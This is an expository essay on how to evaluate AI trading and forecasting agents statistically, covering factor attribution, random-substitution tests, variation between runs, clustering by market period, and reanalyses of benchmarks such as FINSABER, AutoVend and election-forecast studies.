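The total returns are also medians over several runs, while the attribution figures are averages. For example, three runs with sums of 55, 56 and 0 would have a median of 55 and an average of 37. One bad run could therefore account for the rest of GPT-5.5's gap, but the paper does not report the runs separately.

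### What the selection column can hide

Selection is the part of the return that the common return and the styles do not explain. The attributed returns seem to be net of trading costs, because GLM-5.1's sum of 5.1 is close to the 7 points that the same calculation gives from its total return after costs. The formula has no separate term for these costs, so they probably lower the selection figure.

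GLM-5.1 bought and sold stock worth about 100 times the value of its portfolio each year. At an average cost of 0.10%, its trading costs came to about 22 points over the whole test, or a third of its selection loss. The same calculation gives 22 points for Gemini-3.1-Pro, more than half of its selection loss. The four agents with the worst selection were also the four that traded most. These costs are real losses, but an agent that trades too much needs a different remedy from one that picks bad stocks.

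Missing factors also affect selection. KTD-FIN has no factor for company size, value (how cheap a stock is relative to its assets or earnings) or industry. MSCI's *Barra China Equity Model (CNE5)*, a commercial model from about 2013, has one factor for the Chinese market, 32 for industries and 10 for styles, including size and two measures of value.

Suppose chip makers are 10% of the stocks and an agent puts 30% of its money in them. If they beat the other stocks by 40% for reasons unrelated to the nine styles, the agent gains about eight percentage points relative to the average stock. KTD-FIN would count all eight as selection, even if the agent chose among chip makers at random. The agent could fill its portfolio with chip makers without knowing what they make, simply by buying the stocks that have risen most. Jacobs and Levy describe a related error in regressions without industry factors.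 Many oil companies are large, so such a regression attributes part of the effect of an oil price change to size.

Adding factors doesn't always make the split more accurate, because with enough of them an evaluator can describe any successful strategy as a style in hindsight. The danger is greater in finance because researchers have proposed hundreds of factors, many of which stop working. Jacobs and Levy cite a study of 97 published patterns in stock returns whose average profit was 26% lower outside the original data and 58% lower after publication. As with forecasts, the evaluator should therefore fix the list of factors before the test.

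### When exposures change

An agent can hold more stock before the market rises and less before it falls. The resulting gain appears in a different term in each of the two regressions.

Suppose the market gains 10% in the first half of a year and loses 10% in the second, with similar daily fluctuations in both halves. An agent holds an index fund for the first half and cash for the second, so it gains 10%. If we ignore compounding and interest, the time-series regression gives it a beta of about 0.5. The market's returns add up to zero over the year, so this beta explains none of the gain, and the whole 10% appears as alpha. A cross-sectional regression uses the agent's actual holdings each day, so it attributes the 10% to the common part and none of it to selection. This is correct because the agent never chose between stocks.

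*From Knowing to Doing* gives a formula for the common part of the return that would produce the same figure for every agent, but the published figures range from 29.5 to 42.5. The calculation probably multiplied the common return by each agent's share of money in stocks. If so, the 13-point range reflects both when each agent held cash and how much it held on average, and the table doesn't separate the two.

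An evaluator with daily holdings can split the return from each factor into a static part and a timing part, using the same identity that split forecast scores. The *static* part is the average exposure times the average factor return, which the agent would have earned by keeping its exposure constant at its average. The *timing* part is the covariance of exposure and factor return, which is positive if exposure tended to be higher when the factor did well.

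*Bayesian Parametric Portfolio Policies* (2026) applies this split to a statistical rule that adjusts its factor exposures over time. The rule beat the market by 7.05 points a year. Static exposures contributed 4.97 points and timing contributed 2.08, which was three standard errors above zero. Two common rules based only on risk also changed their exposures every month, but their timing parts were 0.11 and −0.12 points, so changing exposures often is not evidence of good timing.

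### Whether factor timing deserves credit

A constant tilt deserves little credit, even if it was deliberate, because an investor can usually buy the same exposure cheaply through index funds. The gains may also not last. Jacobs and Levy cite research showing that small and cheap stocks have a substantial chance of doing worse than large and expensive ones over three to five years, although they did better on average from 1963 to 2016. KTD-FIN covers little more than two years. All ten of its agents gained from their styles, but their tilts were broadly similar, so the ten gains are close to a single observation.

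A fund with fixed exposures cannot reproduce market timing, and there is some evidence that people can time the market. In *Time-Varying Fund Manager Skill*, Kacperczyk, Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2014) found that the fund managers who picked stocks well in booms also timed the market well in recessions, and that their funds beat others. A measure of selection alone would miss these managers' timing skill. The study proposes a measure that gives timing more weight in recessions and stock picking more weight in booms.

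Many investors doubt that anyone can time styles reliably. *Dynamic Factor Allocation Leveraging Regime-Switching Signals* (2024) acknowledges the difficulty but argues that adjusting exposures to market conditions can still help. Results for AI models are mixed. *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing* (2026) tested two kinds of neural network, an LSTM and a transformer, that trade futures, which are contracts on the future price of an asset. Only their results on stock indexes stood out after a correction for the number of tests. On those indexes, the LSTM had a significant alpha, but market exposure explained most of the transformer's return. Direct tests found no significant market timing by either network.

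An evaluator should therefore report timing in its own column, as with a forecaster's payoff from its lean, and base the standard error for timing on the number of separate timing decisions. A daily record can make that number look much larger than it is. In KTD-FIN, the index gained 24.3% between 9 September and 15 November 2024 and about 10% over the rest of the test. An agent that was fully invested during those ten weeks and held more cash at other times would have a large gain from timing, almost all of it from one decision.

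## Testing an agent against random choices and repeated runs

A factor regression removes only the factors the evaluator thought to include. Another way to remove the market's effect is to compare the agent's return with what random choices would have earned on the same days. If most stocks rose on those days, the random choices would have gained too, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate a beta.

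### How random substitution works

Wang uses this test in rta-bench-1, a benchmark for agents that trade 56 large US stocks. For each purchase or sale in a run, the software keeps the day and direction but replaces the stock with another chosen at random from the same sector. It averages the results over the run and repeats the procedure 1,000 times. The agent's *percentile rank* is the percentage of these 1,000 averages that fall below its own. Agents without skill should rank at 50 on average.

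In this invented example, an agent buys a technology stock and sells an energy stock, and each sector has four other stocks. The figures are percentage points relative to the index over the next five days. A sale counts as a gain if the stock then falls behind the index.

| Decision | Agent's result | Results with the other four stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a technology stock | +5 | +8, +6, +4, +2 |
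| Sell an energy stock | +1 | +3, +2, 0, −1 |

The agent gained 6 points in total. Of the 16 possible combinations of the other stocks, seven give more than 6 points, seven give less and two give exactly 6, so the agent's result is in the middle. The agent beat the index on both decisions, but only because it bought in a strong sector and sold in a weak one.

A second version tests whole portfolios. The software replaces each of the agent's holdings with a random stock from the same sector, keeps the share of money the agent had in each holding every day, and repeats this 200 times.

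Neither version tests the choices it holds fixed. During the 2020 crash, Wang's agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its low and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. The random portfolios copy these percentages, so they also sell near the bottom, and the agents' poor timing doesn't lower their ranks. Choosing replacements from any sector also tests the choice of sector, but not the choice of how much cash to hold. To test that, an evaluator could shift the agent's whole sequence of cash levels by a random number of weeks. In a year with one crash, though, the result would depend mostly on one decision.

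The test also fails to remove some factors that it seems to remove. Suppose half the stocks in every sector are volatile, and in a rising market these gain two points more per week than the rest. An agent that picks at random among the volatile stocks beats the average random replacement by one point. If single stocks in a sector differ from their average by about four points in a typical week, an average over 100 random decisions varies by only 0.4 points. The agent therefore ranks near the 99th percentile even though it can't tell one volatile stock from another, and it would rank near the bottom in a falling market. Choosing replacements of similar volatility would fix this, but the evaluator would then have to decide which factors matter, as in a regression.

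### Choosing a fair random opponent

The random choices have to match the agent in everything that the evaluator doesn't want to test, such as how much it trades. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), an agent based on the small model GPT-4.1 nano lost 2.77% on four prediction-market episodes, while a random agent lost 0.13%. The language model lost more because it traded 25 times as much, 2,077 contracts compared with 83. It lost about 5.3 cents per contract and the random agent lost about 6.2 cents, so its choices were no worse than random.

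*Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024) compares entrants in an investment contest with 1,000 random portfolios, each with ten equally weighted assets that change at every submission date. The random portfolios that only bet on rising prices fluctuated more than most entrants' portfolios, so a comparison of returns also reflects the difference in risk. Giving each random portfolio the same weights as one entrant's would avoid this problem. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) comes closer to Wang's method by keeping the timing, sector and location of investors' deals and randomizing the companies.

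An agent can also beat the index because its list of available stocks was drawn up with hindsight. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2008) tested ten random strategies on such a list of 500 US stocks over 2001–2006. The strategies earned about 9% a year on average and strongly outperformed the S&P 500. Wang's list has the same bias, because it contains today's largest companies. Held in equal amounts, they returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. Comparing an agent with random stocks from the same list, rather than with the index, removes this advantage.

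*Randomized Control in Performance Analysis and Empirical Asset Pricing* (2024) warns that the result of such a test depends on how the evaluator constructs the random portfolios. If random portfolios beat the index, that does not show that most strategies would. The evaluator should fix the rules for the random choices in advance, as with the list of factors.

### What 91 runs showed

Wang tested six models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.2 3B. Each managed $100,000, could hold up to ten stocks, and made trading decisions after every fifth trading day. Orders were filled at the next day's opening price. Most models traded each period both with real company names and "blind", with names and dates hidden. The last column below averages Wang's published alphas for each period.

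| Period | Index fund | All 56 stocks equally | Agents' average share in stocks (blind runs) | Agents' average alpha, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2026, rally | +12.1% | +11.4% | 57% | −0.8% |
| 2022, bear market | −18.6% | −12.4% | 44% | −2.3% |
| 2020, crash and rebound | +17.2% | +40.1% | 49% | −3.9% |

No run had a significant alpha, and the largest was 1.79 standard errors from zero. In the median run, exposure made up 78% of the absolute size of the return's parts. (On this measure, a run that gained 6% from one factor and had an alpha of −2% would score 75%.)

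A single run is weak evidence, since its alpha would have to be about 14% a year to be statistically significant. The average over all runs is more informative, at −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang calculated this interval by resampling the 18 combinations of model and period, because runs of the same model in the same period are not independent. But different models in the same period also trade in the same market. If each period is treated as one cluster, the three averages in the table give a wider interval, from about −6% to +1.5%. Even with this wider interval, a large edge shared by all these agents is unlikely, though one of the six models could have a modest edge that the average hides.

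The substitution tests gave similar results.

| What the software replaced | What it kept | Agents' average rank |
|---|---|---|
| The stock in each decision, within its sector | Day, direction and sector | 54 |
| Each holding, within its sector | Daily weights and sector | 48 |
| Each holding, with a stock from any sector | Daily weights | 55 |

Chance would typically move an average rank by about 3 points if the 91 runs were independent, and by about 7 if they were equivalent to only 18 independent runs. None of the three ranks is clearly different from 50. Wang concludes that choosing sectors added a little, but the rise from 48 to 55 is too small to establish that.

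Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile on their decisions and six ranked below the 5th. Chance would put about nine runs in these two groups, and it would put 13 or more there 12% of the time even if the runs were independent. A few agents may have favoured one kind of stock within each sector, which would push runs to both extremes.

An average rank of 54 doesn't rule out skill, because the test could have detected a large advantage in picking stocks but not a small one. A run had about 100 decisions, so with the same four-point weekly variation as before, a real edge of 0.1 points per decision would raise the expected rank only to 57. That edge could add about 5% a year to the return of a fully invested portfolio that replaced its stocks every week.

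The substitution test also points to when the agents held cash as a reason for their negative alphas. Wang suggests that their stock choices may have cost them money, but their portfolios did about as well as random ones with the same daily weights. A regression with fixed betas counts bad timing as negative alpha, and the average alpha was lowest in 2020, when the agents sold near the bottom.

Wang also reports that the stocks agents sold beat the index fund by 0.32% over the next five days, at 2.2 standard errors, and interprets this as selling too early. About half of that difference reflects the stock list, since the returns in the first table imply that the average stock on the list beat the fund by about 0.16% per five days. Only the remaining half, about one standard error, can count against the agents. The stocks they bought beat the fund by 0.18%, almost exactly as much as a random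 stock from the list would have.

The agents did not beat random choices, and leaked information can't explain that, because it would have made them look better. On the 2026 data, one simple headline rule earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched news to prices by date and traded at the day's close. It lost 0.07% per trade when the backtest used publication times and traded at the next opening price, because many of the headlines had come out after the close. The agents saw only headlines that were already public, but they may have remembered 2020 and 2022 from their training. When GPT-5.6 Luna was asked, without any data, how stocks had moved in 2022, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves.

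The test used small and mid-size models, each called once per decision, without research tools or a long memory. They saw only public prices and news about large companies, whose share prices adjust to news faster than those of small companies. The result therefore does not show that language models in general cannot pick stocks. In KTD-FIN, larger models with research tools also showed no clear gain from stock selection, but they were choosing among Chinese stocks and had no access to news.

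### Removing or swapping the news

An evaluator can also test whether an agent benefits from a source of information by taking it away. Wang ran GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash without headlines and compared each run with one that had them, using the same model, period and seed. In a second experiment, every stock with news received the headlines of another stock with news, with the company names changed to match the receiving stock. The agents still had the usual amount and style of news, but it was about the wrong company. If they were learning something useful from the news, both changes should have made them perform worse.

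| Change | Pairs of runs | Change in return, points (95% interval) | Change in average five-day result per decision, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No headlines | 18 | −0.3 (−3.4 to +2.7) | +0.09 (−0.08 to +0.24) |
| Another company's headlines | 18 | −2.2 (−5.3 to +1.1) | +0.15 (−0.05 to +0.38) |

Neither change made a detectable difference. The intervals for returns are wide, so the right headlines could have added three to five points. The intervals for decisions are narrower, so headlines could have improved the average decision by at most 0.08 points under the first interval and 0.05 under the second.

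The agents cited news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, and all five actively trading models tended to choose stocks with positive headlines. But the news score in their prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with returns over the next five days.

When agents sold holdings after bad news, they were probably reacting to prices, which the news had already affected, rather than to the headlines. Agents that saw headlines sold 31.4% of their holdings with recent bad news and 20.3% of their other holdings. When Wang hid the headlines, the agents still sold 31.2% of the holdings with bad news.

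### How much two runs of the same agent differ

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can trade differently when it sees the same market again. In Wang's tests, pairs of runs with the same model and period but different seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Pairs with the same seed differed by 5.4 points, so changing the seed was not the main cause. The seed in rta-bench-1 fixes only the aliases that hide company names, not the model's random choices. Small changes to the code between some of those runs may also have contributed.

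If returns roughly follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of 5.2/1.128, or 4.6 points, for a single run. The best and worst of six equally good models, with one run each, would then typically finish about 12 points apart. The 8.7-point gap uses averages of several runs for some models, but it is still poor evidence that one model is better than another.

More runs reduce this noise. The difference between two models with k runs each has a standard error of 4.6 × √(2/k) points, and the detectable gap is 2.8 times that.

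| Runs per model | Standard error of the difference | Gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 18 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 11 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 6 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 4 |

An evaluator would need about 83 runs of each model to detect a two-point gap. Even then, the result would apply only to the period tested, because every run has the same market conditions.

In the blind runs, GPT-5.6 Luna's average return was 1.5 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash's in 2026 and 4.7 points higher in 2022, but 12.8 points lower in 2020. With six runs of Luna and four of Gemini in each period, these differences have a standard error of about 3 points from variation between runs. Gemini would therefore probably lead again in new runs over 2020. But that lead is a poor guide to other years, because Gemini held more stock and the market recovered.

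Let σ be the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs, and τ the standard deviation that the luck of the period adds to the difference between the two models. With k runs of each model in each of P independent periods, the average difference has variance

(τ² + σ²/k) / P.

Adding runs reduces only σ²/k and leaves τ unchanged. If one model's beta is 0.35 higher than the other's and the market's annual standard deviation is 16%, τ is 0.35 × 16 = 5.6 percentage points. In Wang's runs, σ is 6.5.

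| Periods | Runs per model in each period | Standard error of the average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.3 |

Four periods with one run each give a more precise answer than 100 runs over one period. A factor regression or a substitution test can reduce τ by removing exposure to the factors it accounts for, but luck from other factors remains.

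Evaluators often run an agent several times over the same period. *StockBench* (2025) runs each agent three times and averages the returns, but all three runs cover the same four months of 2025. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had language models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with five seeds per model. All five models lost money on average. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average return of −7.9%, but its seeds ranged from −32.9% to +34.1%. That range suggests a standard error of about 13 points for the average, so GPT-5.4's three-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is weak evidence that it bets better.

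All the seeds also covered the same unusual season, which had 3.28 goals per match against a historical average of 2.67, and 82 draws instead of the usual 97. A model that happened to underrate draws could have gained from the low number of draws in every seed. Grady and colleagues warn that pooling the seeds may overstate statistical significance for this reason.

### Agents that do other work

To replace an agent's choices with random ones, the evaluator must know what the other options would have paid. This is easy for stocks, because the evaluator has all the prices. For sports bets, the evaluator can keep the match and the stake and pick a random outcome, preferably at similar odds. The bookmakers' margin in KellyBench is around 5.3%, so random bets should lose about 5% of the money staked, and an agent that loses less has done better than chance.

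In a simulated business, unlike in most work, the evaluator can see what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently by changing a decision and running the simulation again. For an agent that stocks vending machines, the evaluator could replace the product in each delivery with a random one from the same category and keep the date, machine and quantity the same. The evaluator has to rerun everything after the changed decision, because a bad product also leaves less money for later orders.

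*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates 180 days of a business with 20 vending machines. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan, chooses products and prices, orders stock and pays for each visit to a machine. The paper uses a fixed set of inventory rules as the reference instead of random choices. Each language model had three runs in the same simulated world.

| Agent | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | As share of average |
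|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 11% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 46% |
| Fixed rules, three different worlds | 209 | 2 | 1% |

Three runs are enough to show that GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rules in this world and the other four models did not. Intervals based on only three runs are wide, but none of the models' 95% intervals includes the rules' result. The gaps between GLM and DeepSeek and between Claude and Kimi are smaller than their standard errors, so these runs don't justify ranking GLM above DeepSeek or Claude above Kimi.

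The last row shows how much results vary because of luck in the world alone. The fixed rules make no random choices, so their results vary only because customer demand differs between worlds. That variation was just 1%, probably because random changes in demand mostly average out over 20 machines and 180 days. A language model's decisions might be more sensitive to differences between worlds, so the evaluator should also run the models in several worlds.

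*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has agents run a startup in a one-year simulation, with three seeds per model. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average and GLM-5 with $1.21 million. But Opus finished one seed with only $750,000, so the standard error of its average is at least $260,000, more than four times its lead over GLM-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt in two of its three seeds. When some runs end in bankruptcy, reporting the number of bankruptcies beside the average, as *YC-Bench* does, is more informative than reporting the average alone.

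Large differences between runs are an old problem in these tests. *Vending-Bench* (2025) found that even its best model had runs that failed badly, and it made low variation between runs one condition for calling the benchmark solved. Its successor averages five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Runs also differ on shorter tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, three runs from the same starting state scored between 0 and 0.679.

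Coding benchmarks have less noise because they average over many tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026). An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Results still varied at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, because the software that runs models is not perfectly repeatable.

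Repeating these runs does not remove the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. One agent, using the model Devstral 2, solved 63.5% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. If the 500 tasks were an independent random sample, a single run's score would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Averaging ten runs reduces that only to 1.9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The uncertainty about other projects is larger, since almost half the tasks come from Django.

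In a simulation, the evaluator can create new worlds as well as new runs, but all the worlds share the designers' assumptions. AutoVend bases its demand on sales records from real machines, but Shi and colleagues chose how strongly the simulated customers respond to prices and did not check this against data. If real customers care less about prices than the simulated ones, an agent that keeps prices low could do well in every simulated world and still earn too little from real machines.

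## Testing over periods in which the shared factor differs

An evaluator can't rerun 2020 with a different stock market or 2024 with a different election winner, so they need results from other periods to see how a system performs when a shared factor takes another value. A thousand questions from one period may contain only one draw of the factor that matters most. In that case, the evaluator should use the number of periods as the sample size instead of the number of questions.

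Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, show why with a version of the earlier formula for equal clusters. With T periods of N questions each as the clusters, and ρ as the correlation within a period, the overall average has variance

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding questions shrinks only the first term. A thousand flips count as about nine independent flips if they all share one hidden coin, but as 35 if they are divided among four hidden coins.

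With many flips per coin, the committed forecaster beats the calibrated forecaster half the time over one period, a quarter of the time over two, and an eighth of the time over three. Over twenty periods, it wins about 1% of the time.

### When a new period is a new draw

In a *backtest*, a forecaster gets only information from before a past date and predicts what came next. Paleka and colleagues recommend running backtests over several separate periods, and add that the date of the forecasts has to change, not just the dates on which the questions resolve.

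Suppose a system makes all its forecasts in September 2024, for questions that resolve in the first, second and third quarters of 2025. The evaluator has three sets of outcomes, but the November election, still undecided when the forecasts are made, affects them all. If the system assumes a Republican win, it gains in every quarter and its record looks consistent. If it instead forecasts the second and third quarters in January 2025, every competitor already knows who won, so its guess about the election affects only the first set.

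Two periods are separate draws of a shared factor only if the first draw was settled before the second set of forecasts was made. Stock returns in periods that do not overlap are nearly unrelated, so a trading test can use consecutive periods. But a boom that lasts for years may favor the same kinds of stock in each period.

### Choosing periods and comparing them

The evaluator should choose the periods by what the factor did, before seeing any scores. Wang, for example, chose a rally, a bear market and a crash. *From Knowing to Doing* labels its ten short windows by how the Chinese index moved. The index gained 24.3% in one window and 12.1% in another, lost 6.5% in a third, and moved by about 1% or less in the other seven. Only one of the ten windows therefore has a clear decline. Five pairs of neighboring windows also overlap, one of them by a single day, so the ten are not fully independent.

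Each period needs its own line in the results. In this invented example, A's lead over B has a standard error of 1 point within each period.

| Period | Market | A's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rose | +5 |
| 2 | Rose | +4 |
| 3 | Fell | −3 |
| 4 | Rose | +1 |
| 5 | Fell | −2 |

The average lead is 1 point, and the five leads have a variance of 12.5. The standard error of the average is therefore √(12.5/5), or 1.6, so the lead is well within the range of chance. Variation within periods explains only 1 of the 12.5. The remaining 11.5 means that A's true lead typically varies by about 3.4 points from one period to another. A standard error based only on the variation within periods would be 1/√5, or 0.45, which would make the lead appear significant.

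A leads by 3.3 points on average when the market rises and trails by 2.5 when it falls, which suggests that the variation comes from A's greater exposure to the market. If an evaluator deliberately picks unusual periods, the overall average depends on how many of each kind they pick. Weighting the periods by how often each kind occurs in the long run corrects this.

### Two tests for longer records

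With dozens of forecast dates, the evaluator can use formal tests. The Diebold-Mariano test described earlier compares two forecasters' average scores, so it can miss that one is better in calm markets and the other in volatile ones. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) presents a test of the stronger hypothesis that nobody could have used the information available at the time to predict which forecaster would be more accurate.

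The test needs both forecasters' scores on each date and a record of some condition before each forecast, such as whether volatility was high. If the forecasts are one period ahead and the condition has two values, the evaluator takes the dates with one value, squares the average score difference, divides by the average squared difference, and multiplies by the number of those dates. The evaluator then does the same for the other value and adds the two results.

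Suppose forecaster A's Brier score is better than B's by 0.02 on average in 20 calm months and worse by 0.02 in 20 volatile months, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in each group. The average difference over all 40 months is zero, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic is also zero. The conditional test gives 20 × 0.0004/0.0013 = 6.15 for each group, or 12.3 in total, well above 5.99, the 5% threshold of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. But if all the volatile months belong to one crisis, they are only one example of volatility.

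In the published version, Giacomini and White (2006) add a rule for choosing between forecasters that uses past results to estimate how the difference in their scores depends on the condition, then picks the one expected to do better under current conditions. The rule works only for conditions that people can observe in advance. If an agent does badly in years when the market falls, an investor can learn its exposure from past results, but still can't tell in January whether to use the agent that year.

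Giacomini and Rossi, in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, test whether the relative accuracy of two forecasters changes over time. Their *fluctuation test* averages the difference in scores over a window of fixed length, divides the average by its standard error, and repeats this as the window moves through the record. The test needs no information about conditions, and Krueger's R function for it takes only the two series of scores and a window size between 10% and 90% of the record.

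Because the test examines many windows, it needs a stricter threshold, about 2.8 standard errors when each window covers half the record. Suppose A leads by an average of 0.02 over 50 dates and then trails by an average of 0.02 over the next 50, with a standard deviation of 0.04 around each average. The overall average is again zero, but the first window's average is 3.2 standard errors from zero, so the test detects the change. Giacomini and Rossi also propose a test designed for a single permanent reversal.

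Changes of this kind are common in economics. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows that both the Federal Reserve and a survey of professional forecasters predicted too little inflation between 1970 and 1980 and too much for the next two decades. A forecaster who always leaned towards high inflation could have beaten them for the first ten years and then done worse than them for twenty. The forty quarterly forecasts of the 1970s would have provided little evidence about the later period, because persistent oil shocks affected many of them. Rossi therefore recommends measuring accuracy within shorter periods as well as on average.

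Neither test helps if the factor kept the same value throughout the record, and neither is practical with only three or four periods. Most evaluations of AI systems have at least one of these problems, so a table with one row per period is usually the best the evaluator can do.

### Language-model traders over two decades

The early claims for language-model traders came from short tests. FinMem, an agent with a layered memory of past events, was tested on five stocks over six months. FinAgent, which adds tools and chart reading, was tested on six stocks over six months, and TradingAgents was tested on three stocks over three months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINSABER, a framework for testing whether such results hold up over more years and more companies.

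They began by repeating FinMem's test on four of its stocks, from 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023. The table shows total returns.

| Stock | Buy and hold | FinMem, as first reported | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o mini | FinMem, rerun with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | +61.8% | +19.9% | +5.3% |
| Netflix | +43.1% | +36.4% | +32.5% | +16.2% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | +4.9% | +2.8% | −20.1% |
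| Microsoft | +21.2% | +23.3% | −7.1% | +12.8% |
| Average | +7.6% | +31.6% | +12.0% | +3.6% |

Most of the advantage disappeared even in the original period. With GPT-4o mini, FinMem beat buying and holding on the two stocks that fell but did worse on the two that rose. FinAgent did the same with both models. An agent that keeps part of its money in cash would produce this pattern without any skill. Cash alone cannot explain a gain on Tesla, but one well-timed purchase could, because the stock fell by more than half and then recovered part of the loss within those six months.

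Li and colleagues then extended the test to 2004–2024, or as far back as each stock traded. They also replaced the famous companies with stocks from historical S&P 500 lists, including companies that later left the stock market. They used each selection rule to choose new stocks as the test moved through the years, and the agents traded each stock separately. The table lists the annual return first, then the Sharpe ratio.

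| Stocks | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 37.8%, 0.63 | 42.2%, 0.64 | 59.8%, 0.55 |
| Netflix | 23.9%, 0.62 | 12.6%, 0.29 | 16.8%, −0.51 |
| Random choice (91 stocks) | 6.7%, 0.32 | −0.1%, −0.25 | 4.5%, 0.09 |
| Strong past returns (84 stocks) | 9.9%, 0.38 | 3.6%, 0.03 | 14.0%, 0.10 |

The agents earned clearly higher returns than the simpler strategies on only one of the four famous stocks, Tesla, and even there FinAgent had a lower Sharpe ratio than buying and holding. On the random stocks, both agents did worse on both measures. FinAgent's 14.0% return on stocks with strong past returns is the best in its group, but its low Sharpe ratio suggests that a few very large gains raised the average.

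For the random stocks, Li and colleagues report p-values of 0.000003 for buy and hold against FinMem and 0.0008 against FinAgent. These probably overstate the evidence, because stocks in the same year share a market and the tests may treat each stock in each window as a separate observation.

Neither agent had a significant alpha in the regressions on market returns. FinAgent's highest alpha was 6.6% a year with a p-value of 0.345, which implies a standard error of about 7 points. The true alpha could be anywhere from about −7% to +20%, so this result alone does not rule out a large edge. The evidence against FinMem is stronger, because its alphas were negative for both groups of stocks and it paid five to nine times as much in commissions as FinAgent, relative to trading results.

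Li and colleagues also classified each year as bull if the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, bear if it lost at least 20%, and sideways otherwise.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, bull years | Sharpe ratio, bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

They conclude that the agents are too cautious in bull markets and too aggressive in bear markets. The Sharpe ratio cannot establish this, because moving half of a portfolio into cash halves both its return above the cash rate and its fluctuations, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Poor timing or high trading costs would explain low ratios in both kinds of year at least as well. The bear-market result may also rest on a single year, since under a strict reading of the rule 2008 is the only bear year in the two decades. The index narrowly missed the threshold in 2022.

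The study is good evidence that the original claims depended on a few stocks and months. It is weaker evidence about current agents, because its models date from 2024 and the agents could not manage a portfolio of several stocks.

### Live trading contests

In a live contest, agents trade before the outcome is known, so they cannot remember it from training. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gives language models current prices, news and social-media signals and has them manage portfolios in US stocks and a second market. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes Agent Market Arena, which runs each agent design with several language models to separate the effect of the design from that of the model. AI-Trader is a third live arena.

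These tests have been short. The LiveTradeBench test lasted 50 days, according to Wang, and Agent Market Arena had been running for two months when its paper appeared in October 2025. The first season of Alpha Arena, a cryptocurrency trading contest among six language models, lasted less than three weeks that fall. US stocks rose for most of the summer and fall of 2025, so the stock contests probably favored whichever agents held the most stock.

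If agents' unexplained returns vary as much as those of Wang's agents, 50 trading days give an estimate of yearly alpha with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. An agent would need a true alpha of about 45% a year for a contest of that length to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Agent Market Arena reports returns, volatility, the largest fall from a peak and the Sharpe ratio, but none of these separates exposure from selection.

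Contests that keep running will eventually include falling markets. But a model released next year cannot trade in this year's market, so a contest can compare two models only over the days when both traded. If developers replace their models every few months, few pairs will have traded at the same time in more than one kind of market.

### Presidential elections

US presidential elections are the hardest case, because each one is a single draw and there are only 25 in a century. Grimmer and colleagues calculated how many elections a skilled forecaster needs to have a 95% chance of calling more winners than a pundit who flips a coin. They assumed that the forecaster's skill never changes and that elections are independent, which makes the task look easier than it is.

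| Share of winners the forecaster calls correctly | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

Even this requirement is weak, because a forecaster can be ahead without its lead being statistically significant. When it has a 95% chance of leading, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect its skill only about half the time.

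Distinguishing two good forecasters takes much longer. If one side has an 89% chance in every election, a forecaster who always says 89% needs 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of building a better record than one who always says 85%.

Results from individual states help only somewhat, because polling errors in different states tend to go in the same direction. Grimmer and colleagues simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, treating its forecasts as perfect. Reliably distinguishing those forecasts from *The Economist*'s took 21 elections, or 84 years, when they were compared on state-level Brier scores, but more than 4,000 years were not enough when they were compared on the absolute error in electoral votes.

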